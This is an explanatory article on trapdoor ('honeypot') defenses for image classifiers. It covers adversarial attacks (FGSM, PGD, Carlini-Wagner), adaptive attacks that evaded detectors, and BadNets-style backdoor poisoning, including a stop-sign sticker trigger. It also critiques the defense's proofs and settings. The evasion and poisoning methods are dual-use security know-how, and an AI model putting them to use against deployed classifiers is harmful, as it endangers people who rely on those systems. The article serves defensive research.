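# Trapdoor and honeypot defenses against adversarial examples

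## Adversarial examples, detectors and backdoors

A trapdoor defense protects a neural network classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of labels) against inputs altered to make it err. The owner trains a deliberate weakness into the network, expects an attacker searching for weaknesses to find that one first, and checks incoming inputs for signs of it. Shan, Wenger and colleagues proposed the method in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020) and described it as a honeypot, after the decoy machines that network administrators set out for intruders. In their tests, it detected more than 90% of standard attacks. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini broke the basic version before the paper went to print, and another attack broke a repaired version in 2021.

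### How attackers search

An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the outputs of the previous layer. An input's activation vector at an inner layer is the list of that layer's outputs for the input. The last layer gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the correct label.

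An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, labelled a gibbon after they had shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They explained such errors as the result of many small changes adding up. If a neuron's output is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and the weights have average size *m*, then moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by ε*mn*. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, *n* is 784, so with ε and *m* both at 0.1 the output shifts by 7.84, although each pixel moves by only 0.1. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its contributions mostly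 cancel. Deep networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

To find the right direction for each pixel, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens. Training uses gradients to change the parameters while the data stay fixed. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label *t* in advance, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states the problem this way:

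$$\text{minimise } L(\theta, x', t) \quad \text{subject to } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, *x* for the original input and *x′* for the altered one. The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the input, measured in this case by the largest change to any one pixel.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers usually credit to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, solves the problem in many small steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark for evaluating defenses. In its targeted form each round computes

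$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{k} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{k}, t)\right)\right)$$

The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss for *t*. Then comes the projection, written Π: any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. Shan and colleagues ran PGD for 100 rounds with steps of 0.1 and a budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that began at its original value and always moved the same way would reach the edge of its budget after 80 rounds, and the projection would hold it there for the other 20. (Their paper prints a plus sign in front of the step, which for a targeted loss would drive the input away from *t*. The minus sign is the one in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where Carlini and David Wagner introduced their own attack.)

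The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of the full size ε. It made one of their classifiers misread 89.4 percent of altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises that size plus a constant times a loss, and tries different constants until it finds a nearby input that the model only just misclassifies. The attacker can also require a wider margin of misclassification.

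All of these attacks need gradients. An attacker who can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients is called a white-box attacker. Each attack lowers the loss from its starting point and settles in whatever low-loss region it reaches, and the trapdoor defense depends on this behavior.

### Detectors and how to score them

One response to adversarial examples is to train the classifier on them, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a somewhat larger network and cut that digit classifier's error rate on FGSM attacks from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. Shan and colleagues object that an attacker can get past such training with a new attack, or with larger changes than the training covered. Other researchers tried to recognise attacks rather than label them correctly. A detector is a test that runs alongside the classifier and rejects inputs that look like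 attacks. The attacker then needs an input that makes the classifier output *t* and that the detector accepts.

A detector is judged by its true positive rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag everything above a threshold, so the owner can trade one rate against the other by moving the threshold. Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, while five benign images score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 gives a true positive rate of 75 percent and a false positive rate of zero. Lowering it to 0.35 catches the fourth attack but also flags one benign image, which raises the true positive rate to 100 percent and the false positive rate to 20 percent.

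Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve (AUC) summarizes the detector's performance in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. In the example, the attack scores higher in 19 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.95. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacker has driven the scores so low that attacks look more benign than benign inputs do.

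A false positive rate that sounds small may still be too high for use. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent will flag 95 attacks and 4,995 benign inputs out of every 100,000 inputs. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, asked researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Shan and colleagues report most of their results at a false positive rate of 5 percent and a few at 2 percent.

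### Ten broken detectors

Carlini and Wagner made that request after testing ten detectors from seven recent papers and bypassing all of them. Six did significantly worse than their designers believed, even against attacks that ignored the detector. One of them examined the classifier's inner layers and had caught 99 percent of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against CW, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent of adversarial images but also flagged 28 percent of benign ones.

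Carlini and Wagner then turned to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. One target was a detector, a second neural network trained to distinguish natural digits from altered ones, which had caught 98 percent of ordinary CW attacks. They combined the classifier and detector into a single function with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "adversarial", and ran the CW attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10 percent.

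Another detector worked on activations, as a trapdoor defense does. It measured how close an input's activation vector at the final hidden layer was to those of training images with the same label, and flagged inputs that were too far away. To evade it on MNIST, the attacker had to add a second penalty to the loss, which rose when the detector was likely to flag the input. This increased the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the detector was useless even against attacks without this penalty, because in 80 percent of cases it scored the adversarial example as more natural than the original picture.

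A third case shows that an attack can fail because it was poorly designed. The detector switched off random neurons, ran the network repeatedly and flagged inputs whose predictions varied too much. It still caught 60 percent of the adversarial examples from the first adaptive attack, because the values of the attackers' loss function varied too widely for gradient descent to make progress. With a better loss function, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. Even so, Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, since evading it required much larger changes to the images, and they named randomisation as the most promising direction for later work.

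Overall, they concluded that nobody had found an intrinsic property that distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images. Detectors had relied on incidental features of a particular attack or dataset. For example, one detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of natural digits are almost always black and attacks tend to change them. An attacker who knows this may be able to leave the border unchanged.

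### Backdoors and decoys

If adversarial examples carry no natural mark, a defender might try to give them one. Shan and colleagues chose to do this with backdoors, which began as an attack. A backdoor is a rule, learned in training, that sends any input carrying a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a chosen label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studied what a dishonest contractor could do to a customer who outsources the training of a network. The contractor copies some randomly picked training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them the backdoor's chosen label, and trains the network on the enlarged set.

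Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST digit as a trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09 percent of the images that carried the trigger. They also backdoored a traffic sign detector to classify stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs, which worked on more than 90 percent of stop signs in their test images. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. A customer who checks such a network on ordinary photographs will see close to normal accuracy and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

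In the last convolutional layer of the traffic sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. So a backdoor leaves a recognisable trace in the activation vector, unlike the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had studied.

A trapdoor is a backdoor that the model's owner plants so that attacks will converge on it. Adding one small pattern to almost any input makes the model assign it label *t*, which gives attacks targeting *t* an easy way to reach a low loss. After training, the owner records the trapdoor signature, which is the average activation vector of inputs that contain the pattern. The detector then rejects any input whose activation vector is too similar to the signature.

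The term "honeypot" comes from network security, where it means a decoy server, account or file with no legitimate use, set up to attract intruders. Employees have no reason to log in to a decoy payroll server, so any attempt is suspicious, and the administrator doesn't need to know what malicious traffic looks like in general. Shan and colleagues wanted the same advantage against adversarial examples. Most earlier defenses had tried to stop attackers from computing these examples or to detect them afterwards by some property of the model, and strong adaptive attacks had beaten those defenses. Shan and colleagues instead proposed making one kind of adversarial example very easy to find, so that the defender could choose in advance what the attacks would look like.

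A trapdoor works a little less well than the comparison with a decoy server suggests. Honest users never touch a decoy server, but every honest input passes through the same neurons of the trapdoored model as the attacks do, and some will produce activation vectors that resemble the signature by chance. The owner therefore has to set a threshold and accept some false positives. A trapdoor also catches only the searches that end up in it, so it misses an attacker who reaches label *t* by another route, with activations unlike the signature.

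### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can avoid the trapdoor depends partly on what they know. Shan and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has the trapdoored model, including its architecture and all its parameter values, but not the detector or any of the training data, clean or trapdoored. They add that if the detector leaks, the owner can reset both it and the trapdoor. Replacing the trapdoor requires retraining the model, because the trapdoor is in the model's parameters.

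Giving away the model makes the detector somewhat harder to keep secret, because anyone who holds the model can compute the activation vector of any input. The trigger, the signature derived from it and the threshold remain hidden, and the protection depends on how hard it is for an attacker to work them out from the model.

Within these limits, Shan and colleagues distinguish three attackers. The static attacker does not know about the trapdoor and runs PGD or CW as if the model were undefended. The skilled attacker knows that the model contains trapdoors and that the detector uses activation vectors, but not what the trapdoors look like or where they are in the image. The oracle attacker knows the shape, position and intensity of every trapdoor and, with access to the model, the full signature.

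Carlini and Wagner had used a similar scale. Their zero-knowledge attacker corresponds to the static one, and they thought any defense should pass this test trivially. High detection rates against static attackers are therefore weak evidence. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker resembles the skilled one but also has training data similar to the defender's. Such an attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another. Against one of the ten detectors, attacks made on a substitute trained on half of the data succeeded 98 percent of the time against a network trained on the other half. Shan and colleagues deny the skilled attacker access to the training data but let it build a substitute by querying the model.

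The oracle attacker is the hardest test, and Shan and colleagues treat the detection rate against it as a lower bound on how well the defense works. That bound holds only for attacks that people have tried. An oracle attacker with the same knowledge and a better loss function can lower the detection rate, as happened with the detector that switched off random neurons.

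## How a trapdoor is planted and how its signature is detected

In Shan and colleagues' method, the owner of a classifier first decides which labels to defend. The owner of a traffic sign classifier might defend a single label, such as the 20 km/h speed limit, or all 43. The owner then plants a separate trapdoor for each defended label.

### The pattern

The following formula adds a trapdoor to an image:

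$$x'_p = x_p + m_p \, (\delta_p - x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is the brightness of one colour channel (red, green or blue) in one pixel, and $x'_p$ is its new value. The pattern δ is an array of random noise with the same dimensions as the image. The mask *M*, with entries *m*, determines how much of the pattern shows at each point. Where *m* is 0 the original value stays, and where *m* is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. Shan and colleagues set *m* to 0 outside the patch and to a small number κ, which they call the mask ratio, inside it. They usually set κ to 0.1, so nine tenths of the original image remains visible under the patch. In their paper's sample pictures, they had to raise κ to 1 to make the trapdoors stand out.

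If a channel has a value of 100 where the pattern has a value of 200, and κ is 0.1, the new value is 100 + 0.1 × (200 − 100) = 110. A channel that started at 230 would drop to 227. The value moves by κ times the gap between the pattern and the original, so the same trapdoor changes different photographs by different amounts. The usual notation for a trapdoored image, *x* + Δ, is therefore shorthand, because Δ depends on the image.

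An attacker running PGD with a budget of 8 cannot copy the change from 100 to 110, because the projection step limits the value to 108. The budget is too small wherever the pattern and the original differ by more than 80. At the extreme, copying a white pattern over a black pixel would take a change of 25.5.

The attacker doesn't need to copy the patch, however. The model chooses its label from the activations in its later layers, where each neuron combines information from many pixels. An attacker can therefore produce most of the patch's effect by changing pixels inside the patch area and the rest by changing pixels elsewhere. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a 6 by 6 patch covers 108 of the 3,072 channel values and changes them by at most 2,754 brightness units in total. An attacker who moves every value by 8 changes the image by 24,576 units, about nine times as much. For this reason,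 the detector compares activations instead of searching the image for a patch.

The small value of κ probably helps here. Shan and colleagues want the trapdoor to be a shorter route to the defended label than any of the model's natural weaknesses. A patch that fully replaced the pixels beneath it could change a value by up to 255, and an attacker limited to changes of 8 might never produce similar activations.

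### One label or all of them

To defend one label, Shan and colleagues use a single square of 6 by 6 pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. When every label has a trapdoor, the model has to tell the patterns apart, and each pattern must produce distinct activations. They therefore give each label five squares of 3 by 3 pixels, scattered at random across the image. They draw the brightness values of each square from a normal distribution whose mean and spread they choose separately for each trapdoor.

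Their face recognition model takes larger photographs, 224 by 224 pixels, so they enlarge the squares to 21 by 21. This keeps each square at the same fraction of the image's width as a 3 by 3 square in a 32 by 32 image. At either size, five squares cover about 4.4 percent of the picture if they don't overlap.

The face model has 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person it labels. Each covers 4.4 percent of the image, so an average pixel lies inside about 56 of them. Shan and colleagues believe that trapdoors interfere with each other more as their number grows, making each one less attractive to attacks. They suggest searching for interfering patterns and replacing them, or developing a measure of interference to use while planting, but leave both to later work. They also leave open how a trapdoor's size, position and brightness affect the defense.

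### Training the model

The owner trains the model to do two things at once. For a single defended label $y_t$, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \ell(y, F_\theta(x)) + \lambda \cdot \ell(y_t, F_\theta(x + \Delta))$$

where $F_\theta$ is the model with parameters θ, ℓ is the loss, and *y* is the correct label of the image *x*. The first term is small when the model labels clean images correctly. The second is small when the model assigns the defended label to trapdoored images. The weight λ controls how much the second goal counts against the first. The formula covers only images whose correct label is not already $y_t$, because stamping a pattern on a 20 km/h sign and labelling it as a 20 km/h sign would teach the model nothing about the pattern.

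Suppose that partway through training, the model gives a clean stop sign a 90 percent probability of being a stop sign and the trapdoored copy a 20 percent probability of being a 20 km/h sign. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the desired label's probability, which is 0.11 for the clean image and 1.61 for the trapdoored copy. If λ is 0.5, the total is 0.91, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the trapdoor. Training can lower the total fastest by making the model respond to the pattern. Once the model gives the trapdoored copy a 97 percent probability of being a 20 km/h sign, the total falls to 0.12, most of it from the clean image.

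To defend all labels, Shan and colleagues replace the second term with a sum of one term for every label except the correct one. For the face model, the sum has 1,282 trapdoor terms for each photograph. Computing them all in every round would be very slow, but the owner can approximate the sum by adding a limited number of trapdoored copies to the training data and training on the mixture, as Gu and colleagues did with their backdoors.

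The number of copies then sets the weight that λ represents. If the data contain *r* trapdoored images for every clean one, and every image counts equally, the total loss is proportional to the average loss on clean images plus *r* times the average loss on trapdoored ones. Shan and colleagues give no value for λ, but they do give values for *r*, which they call the injection ratio.

After training, the owner checks the model's accuracy on clean images, which should match that of a model without trapdoors. The owner also measures the trapdoor success rate, the share of trapdoored test images to which the model assigns the defended label. Shan and colleagues adjusted their settings until this rate was at least 97 percent, and report that all 1,283 trapdoors in the face model reached it.

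### Conflicting settings

The paper contradicts itself on two settings needed to repeat the experiments. A table of configurations for the all-label defense lists an injection ratio of 0.5 for all four datasets, but the text gives 0.1 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and 0.01 for the faces. The text cites another table for these figures, but that table lists only attack settings.

The face dataset has 375,645 training images, so a ratio of 0.5 would give about 188,000 trapdoored copies, or 146 for each of the 1,283 trapdoors. A ratio of 0.01 would give fewer than three for each, which seems far too few to teach a model a faint pattern. Shan and colleagues found that the traffic sign model failed to learn its trapdoor when the ratio fell below about 0.03, or roughly 1,060 copies, and detection failed too.

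The lower figures make more sense if they describe models with a single trapdoor. A ratio of 0.01 would then give the face model's one trapdoor about 3,760 copies, well above the number at which the traffic sign model failed. The paper doesn't confirm this, but it would explain the higher values in the table, which covers the all-label defense.

No such explanation is available for the mask ratio κ, which is 0.1 in the text for all the experiments, including the all-label ones, but 0.2 in the table for the faces. Doubling κ doubles every change that the trapdoor makes. The value of 100 in the earlier example would rise to 120 instead of 110, and a budget of 8 would be too small wherever the pattern and the original differ by more than 40. The face trapdoors may therefore have been easier for the model to learn, and harder for an attacker to copy, than they would have been with a κ of 0.1.

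### The signature and the threshold

Once the model is trained, the owner computes the trapdoor signature:

$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, g(x + \Delta) \,\right]$$

The function *g* gives the activation vector of an input, and 𝔼 is the average over many sample images. The average excludes images that the model already assigned to $y_t$ without the trapdoor, since their activations would mix the pattern's effect with the normal features of that label. Averaging evens out the features of individual images and keeps what the trapdoored images have in common, which is the pattern and the label it produces.

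To compare an input with the signature, the detector uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, writes it as

$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x), \phi) = \frac{h(x) \cdot \phi}{\|h(x)\| \, \|\phi\|}$$

with *h*(*x*) for the activation vector and φ for the signature. To find the numerator, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the model's response to an input doubles in strength but keeps the same proportions between neurons, the similarity stays the same.

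Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that three trapdoored images produce the activation vectors (1, 8, 2), (2, 9, 1) and (3, 7, 3). Their average, (2, 8, 2), is the signature, and its length is √72, or about 8.49. An attack input produces the vector (3, 9, 1), whose length is √91, or about 9.54. Its dot product with the signature is 6 + 72 + 2 = 80, and dividing that by 8.49 × 9.54 gives a cosine similarity of 0.99. The table compares this attack with two other inputs that the model also assigns to the defended label.

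| Input | Activation vector | Similarity to (2, 8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that ended up in the trapdoor | (3, 9, 1) | 0.99 |
| Benign image of the defended label | (7, 4, 3) | 0.71 |
| Attack that found another route | (9, 2, 4) | 0.49 |

To set the detection threshold, Shan and colleagues compute the similarity scores of known benign images and pick a percentile based on the false positive rate they will accept. For a rate of 5 percent, they use the 95th percentile, the score that only one benign image in twenty exceeds. If that score were 0.85 in the example, the detector would reject the first attack and accept the benign image. It would also accept the second attack, because its activations are even less similar to the signature than the benign image's are.

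The owner can build this detector without any attack examples, since the signature comes from trapdoored images and the threshold from benign ones.

When all labels are defended, each has its own signature and threshold. The model classifies the input, and the detector then compares the activation vector with the signature for the label the model chose. Each input needs only one comparison, even in the face model, so adding labels doesn't give benign inputs more chances to be flagged.

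The detector compares an input with the signature for $y_t$ only if the model has assigned the input to $y_t$, and this affects how the owner should choose the threshold. A genuine 20 km/h sign may well share some activations with trapdoored images, because both lead to the same label. If the owner sets the threshold using benign images of all kinds, most of them will belong to other labels and score lower, so the detector may reject more than 5 percent of genuine 20 km/h signs. Shan and colleagues describe their calibration set only as known benign images. An owner who wants the 5 percent rate to hold for each label should use benign images that the model assigns to that label.

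### Which neurons to compare

By default, Shan and colleagues use the activation vector from just before the softmax layer. In their digit classifier, this could mean the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer or the ten scores, one for each digit, that go into the softmax function. Their mathematical analysis fits the hidden layer, because it describes *g* as a set of features to which the model then applies a linear function. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, take the vector to be the ten scores.

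Whether the detector compares the ten scores or the 512 features could matter. A successful attack and a benign image of the target label both give that label the highest score, so the scores provide less information for telling them apart than the features, which can differ even when the final label is the same.

Shan and colleagues also tested other layers, using their traffic sign model, which has six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so each neuron in an early layer responds only to a small patch of the image. Signatures from the first two layers worked less well, but those from every later layer detected more than 96 percent of CW attacks at a 5 percent false positive rate.

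The paper doesn't explain why the first two layers do worse. One possible reason is that their neurons each cover only a small area of the image. The filters in this model are 3 by 3 pixels, so if the trapdoor is a 6 by 6 square in the corner, it can affect the first layer at only about 49 of 1,024 positions, and the second at about 64. Everywhere else the activations are the same as they would be without the trapdoor, so a signature from these layers mostly describes an average traffic sign. An attack can change pixels anywhere in the image, and its early activations need not resemble those of the patch. Deeper neurons combine information from larger areas, so the patch and the attack can have the same effect on them even when they change different pixels.

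The detector doesn't need a whole layer either. Shan and colleagues picked neurons at random from any of the layers after the first two and found that about 900 were enough to keep the detection rate above 96 percent, while a single convolutional layer in the model has several thousand. They found the same with other models, including the one for CIFAR-10. The trapdoor's effect therefore seems to be spread widely through the network, whereas Gu and colleagues had pointed to a few groups of neurons that responded only to their trigger. Because many different subsets work, the owner can switch between them while the model is in use, an option later added to the repaired defense.

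### What it costs

The trapdoors have little effect on accuracy. Shan and colleagues compared models that had a trapdoor for every label with models trained normally, and the largest drop in accuracy was about one percentage point.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.0 |
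| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 0.4 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.6 |

The drop in accuracy doesn't grow with the number of trapdoors. The face model has thirty times as many as the traffic sign model and loses less accuracy. Shan and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. Each trapdoor requires the model to learn one more association between a kind of image and an existing label, and networks of this size can learn thousands of them, partly because normal classification leaves many of their neurons unused. The face model is also much larger than the others, with over 25 million parameters. Bryniarski and colleagues, who tested the designers' trained model, likewise report an accuracy of 87 percent on CIFAR-10.

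The half-point drop in accuracy is large relative to the original error rate, which rises from 0.8 to 1.4 percent on MNIST and doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 percent on the faces. A face recognition system that controls entry to a building would turn away or misidentify twice as many people.

The accuracy figures leave out the benign inputs that the detector rejects. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, if the detector rejects correctly and incorrectly classified images equally often, the share of benign CIFAR-10 images that the model both accepts and labels correctly falls from 87.3 percent without the defense to about 82.6 percent with it. For traffic signs, the share falls from 97.3 to about 91.5 percent. False positives account for most of the loss, so a higher threshold would reduce it.

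Defending all labels increased the number of training epochs, or passes through the training data, from 20 to 30 for the traffic sign and face models. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models needed no extra epochs. Shan and colleagues conclude that the defense adds at most 50 percent to the training time. This holds if every epoch takes equally long. But if an epoch includes the trapdoored copies on top of the clean images, an injection ratio of 0.5 makes each epoch 50 percent longer, and 30 epochs would take 2.25 times as long as the original 20.

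The owner has to retrain the model whenever a trapdoor leaks and needs replacing. Retraining changes the activations throughout the network, so each new version also needs new signatures and thresholds.

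## Why an attack should run into the trapdoor, and what was proved

A trapdoor protects a label only if attackers' searches end up in the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues predict that nearly all of them will. They support this prediction with an argument about the shape of the loss, two theorems, and tests on six standard attacks. The theorems prove less than the paper's abstract says they do, so the tests are the main evidence for the prediction.

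### The shape of the loss

An attacker who wants a model to assign label *t* starts at the original image *x* and changes it to lower the loss for *t*. Around *x*, an ordinary model has scattered regions where this loss is low enough for the model to assign *t*, and the images in them are its natural adversarial examples. Training with trapdoored copies adds another low-loss region, because the second term of the training objective lowers the loss for *t* at *x* + Δ for every training image *x*. Shan and colleagues expect this to create a wide region of very low loss within reach of almost any image, where a search that follows the steepest descent will end. Their paper illustrates this with hypothetical loss curves for a normal and a trapdoored model.

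Training directly ensures only that the loss is low at *x* + Δ, but the attacker starts at *x*, and the slope there determines the first step. Suppose an image can change along only one line, and the loss for *t* is 4 at the starting point, 0.5 in a dip two units to the left, and 0.01 at the trapdoor ten units to the right. If the loss slopes down to the left at the start, gradient descent with small steps ends in the dip instead of reaching the trapdoor. However deep the trapdoor is, the search reaches it only if its basin is wide enough that the loss at *x* slopes down toward it.

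There is some reason to expect such a wide basin, because the pattern has to override whatever else the image shows, so the model must respond to it strongly. A natural adversarial example has to work for only one image. In the first version of their paper, Shan and colleagues described the trapdoor as a shortcut that, with ideal training, becomes the shortest path from any image to the defended label. They stated as an "observation" that attackers will, with high probability, find a change very close to the trapdoor, and the theorems came later.

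That first version also compared the changes pixel by pixel. Against models with a single 6 by 6 trapdoor, CW and its variant Elastic Net produced changes that looked much like the patch, though smaller and with pixels missing. Shan and colleagues gave several reasons for the differences. The model may have learned a slightly altered version of the patch. CW penalises large changes, so it drops unnecessary pixels. An attack also has to work on only one image, while the patch has to work on all of them.

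PGD's changes covered the whole image. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves a pixel that barely matters as far as one that matters a lot. This is a likelier explanation than PGD's iterative process, which Shan and colleagues give as the reason, because CW is iterative too.

### What the theorems say

Theorem 1 covers a trapdoor that works on almost any image the attacker might choose:

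$$\Pr\left(F_\theta(x+\Delta) = y_t \neq F_\theta(x)\right) \ge 1-\mu$$

Here μ is the trapdoor's failure rate, so a trapdoor that works on 97 percent of images has a μ of 0.03. Let *A*(*x*) be the altered image that an attacker makes from *x*. The theorem assumes that its activation vector closely resembles that of the trapdoored image:

$$\cos\left(g(A(x)),\; g(x+\Delta)\right) \ge \sigma, \quad \text{with } \sigma \text{ close to } 1$$

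It concludes that the attack succeeds about as reliably as the trapdoor does:

$$\Pr\left(F_\theta(A(x)) = y_t \neq F_\theta(x)\right) \ge 1-\mu$$

Theorem 2 allows for attackers whose images differ from the ones the owner used to plant the trapdoor. The number ρ measures this difference as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources of images give to any one event. For example, if 40 percent of the owner's photographs and 45 percent of the attacker's show a night scene, ρ is at least 0.05. The attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − (μ + ρ), which is 92 percent when μ is 0.03 and ρ is 0.05. If the two sources have nothing in common, ρ is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

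Both theorems show that an attack resembling the trapdoor will succeed. Detection requires the reverse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor. In the earlier three-neuron example, two attacks reached the defended label, and the detector caught only the one whose activations resembled the signature. Theorem 1 applies to the attack it caught but doesn't rule out the other.

In the abstract, Shan and colleagues nevertheless claim to prove analytically that trapdoors shape the computation of attacks so that attack inputs will have activations very similar to the trapdoors'. The "Limitations" paragraph in the body of the paper is more accurate. There they acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers will follow only the trapdoors, because resemblance is sufficient for a successful attack but may not be necessary. They cite their experiments as evidence that attacks do follow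 the trapdoors.

What the theorems do establish is unsurprising. The model computes its label from the activations, so two images that produce nearly the same activations should get the same label. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested something close to this on 33 backdoored vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches. They calculated the average difference between the activations of triggered and clean images, and added it to the activations of clean test images at one layer. On average, the models then assigned the backdoor's label to 93.7 percent of these images. Activations like those of the trigger are therefore enough to produce the label, at least in these models. This doesn't establish whether attackers have other ways to produce it.

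### The steps of the proof

The proof of Theorem 1 first turns the trapdoor's success rate into a statement about gradients:

$$\Pr\left(\frac{\partial\,[\ln g(x) - \ln g(x+\Delta)]}{\partial x} \ge \eta\right) \ge 1-\mu$$

where η is the gradient needed to reach the defended label. Shan and colleagues say that this follows because the direction from *x* towards *x* + Δ becomes the main gradient for reaching that label. But the success rate only describes which label the model assigns at *x* + Δ. It doesn't determine how the activations change around *x*. A model might respond to the pattern only once nine tenths of it is present. The trapdoor would then work every time, but the gradient at *x* would give no hint of it. A proof that attacks enter the trapdoor would have to rule this out, and the paper assumes it away.

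The notation is also a problem. The formula takes the logarithm of an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, and compares the result with a single threshold. In the digit classifier, the last hidden layer sets all negative values to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The proof then writes the attack's activations as those of the trapdoored image plus a small remainder:

$$g(A(x)) = g(x+\Delta) + \gamma, \quad \text{with } |\gamma| \ll |g(x+\Delta)|$$

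A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a small γ. If the attack's activations were double those of the trapdoored image, the similarity would be 1, but γ would be as long as the trapdoored image's activation vector.

Next, Shan and colleagues drop γ when they take the derivative, arguing that it doesn't depend on *x*. But γ generally does depend on *x*, because both activation vectors do and the attacker computes a new change for each image. A small remainder can also have a large derivative. For example, 0.01 sin(1000*x*) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

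Finally, the proof replaces 1/(*g*(*x* + Δ) + γ) with 1/*g*(*x* + Δ). This is reasonable for entries much larger than the remainder but fails for entries close to zero. The proof ends with an exact lower bound of 1 − μ even though this step is only approximate. Theorem 2 repeats the argument and subtracts ρ at the end, which is valid by the definition of ρ.

These flaws matter less because a simpler argument gives nearly the same result. If the activations differ only slightly, so do the final linear layer's scores, and the label stays the same as long as the defended label was ahead by more than the scores changed. But even a flawless proof of this would not show that a successful attack has to resemble the trapdoor.

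### Do attacks resemble the trapdoor?

Shan and colleagues ran six attacks on a trapdoored traffic sign model and measured the cosine similarity between each attack's activation vector and the signature. For all six, the similarities were clearly higher than for benign images. On a model trained without trapdoors, they found no clear difference between attacks and benign images, so the resemblance comes from planting the trapdoor. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and the face dataset.

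In the first version of the paper, the benign images in this comparison also had the defended label, but they were visibly less similar to the signature than the attacks were. This suggests that the attacks' resemblance to the signature is not explained solely by both leading to the same label.

Research on hostile backdoors has found a similar effect. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes untargeted attacks on backdoored models, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label. The resulting images tended to get the backdoor's label, and their features resembled those of images with the trigger. The paper speculates that the attacks activate the same neurons as the trigger. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measures distances between image features. In feature space, adversarial images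 made against a backdoored model were much closer to triggered images than to adversarial images made against a clean model.

In one respect, these results are stronger evidence than a targeted attack can give, because the attackers were not aiming for the backdoor's label. Karayalçin and colleagues also cite a finding that attacks starting from a triggered image tend to restore its original label. Apparently the easiest way to change the model's output is to switch the backdoor on or, if it is already on, to switch it off. They note that the earlier studies of this connection covered only convolutional networks. The four models that Shan and colleagues tested are also convolutional.

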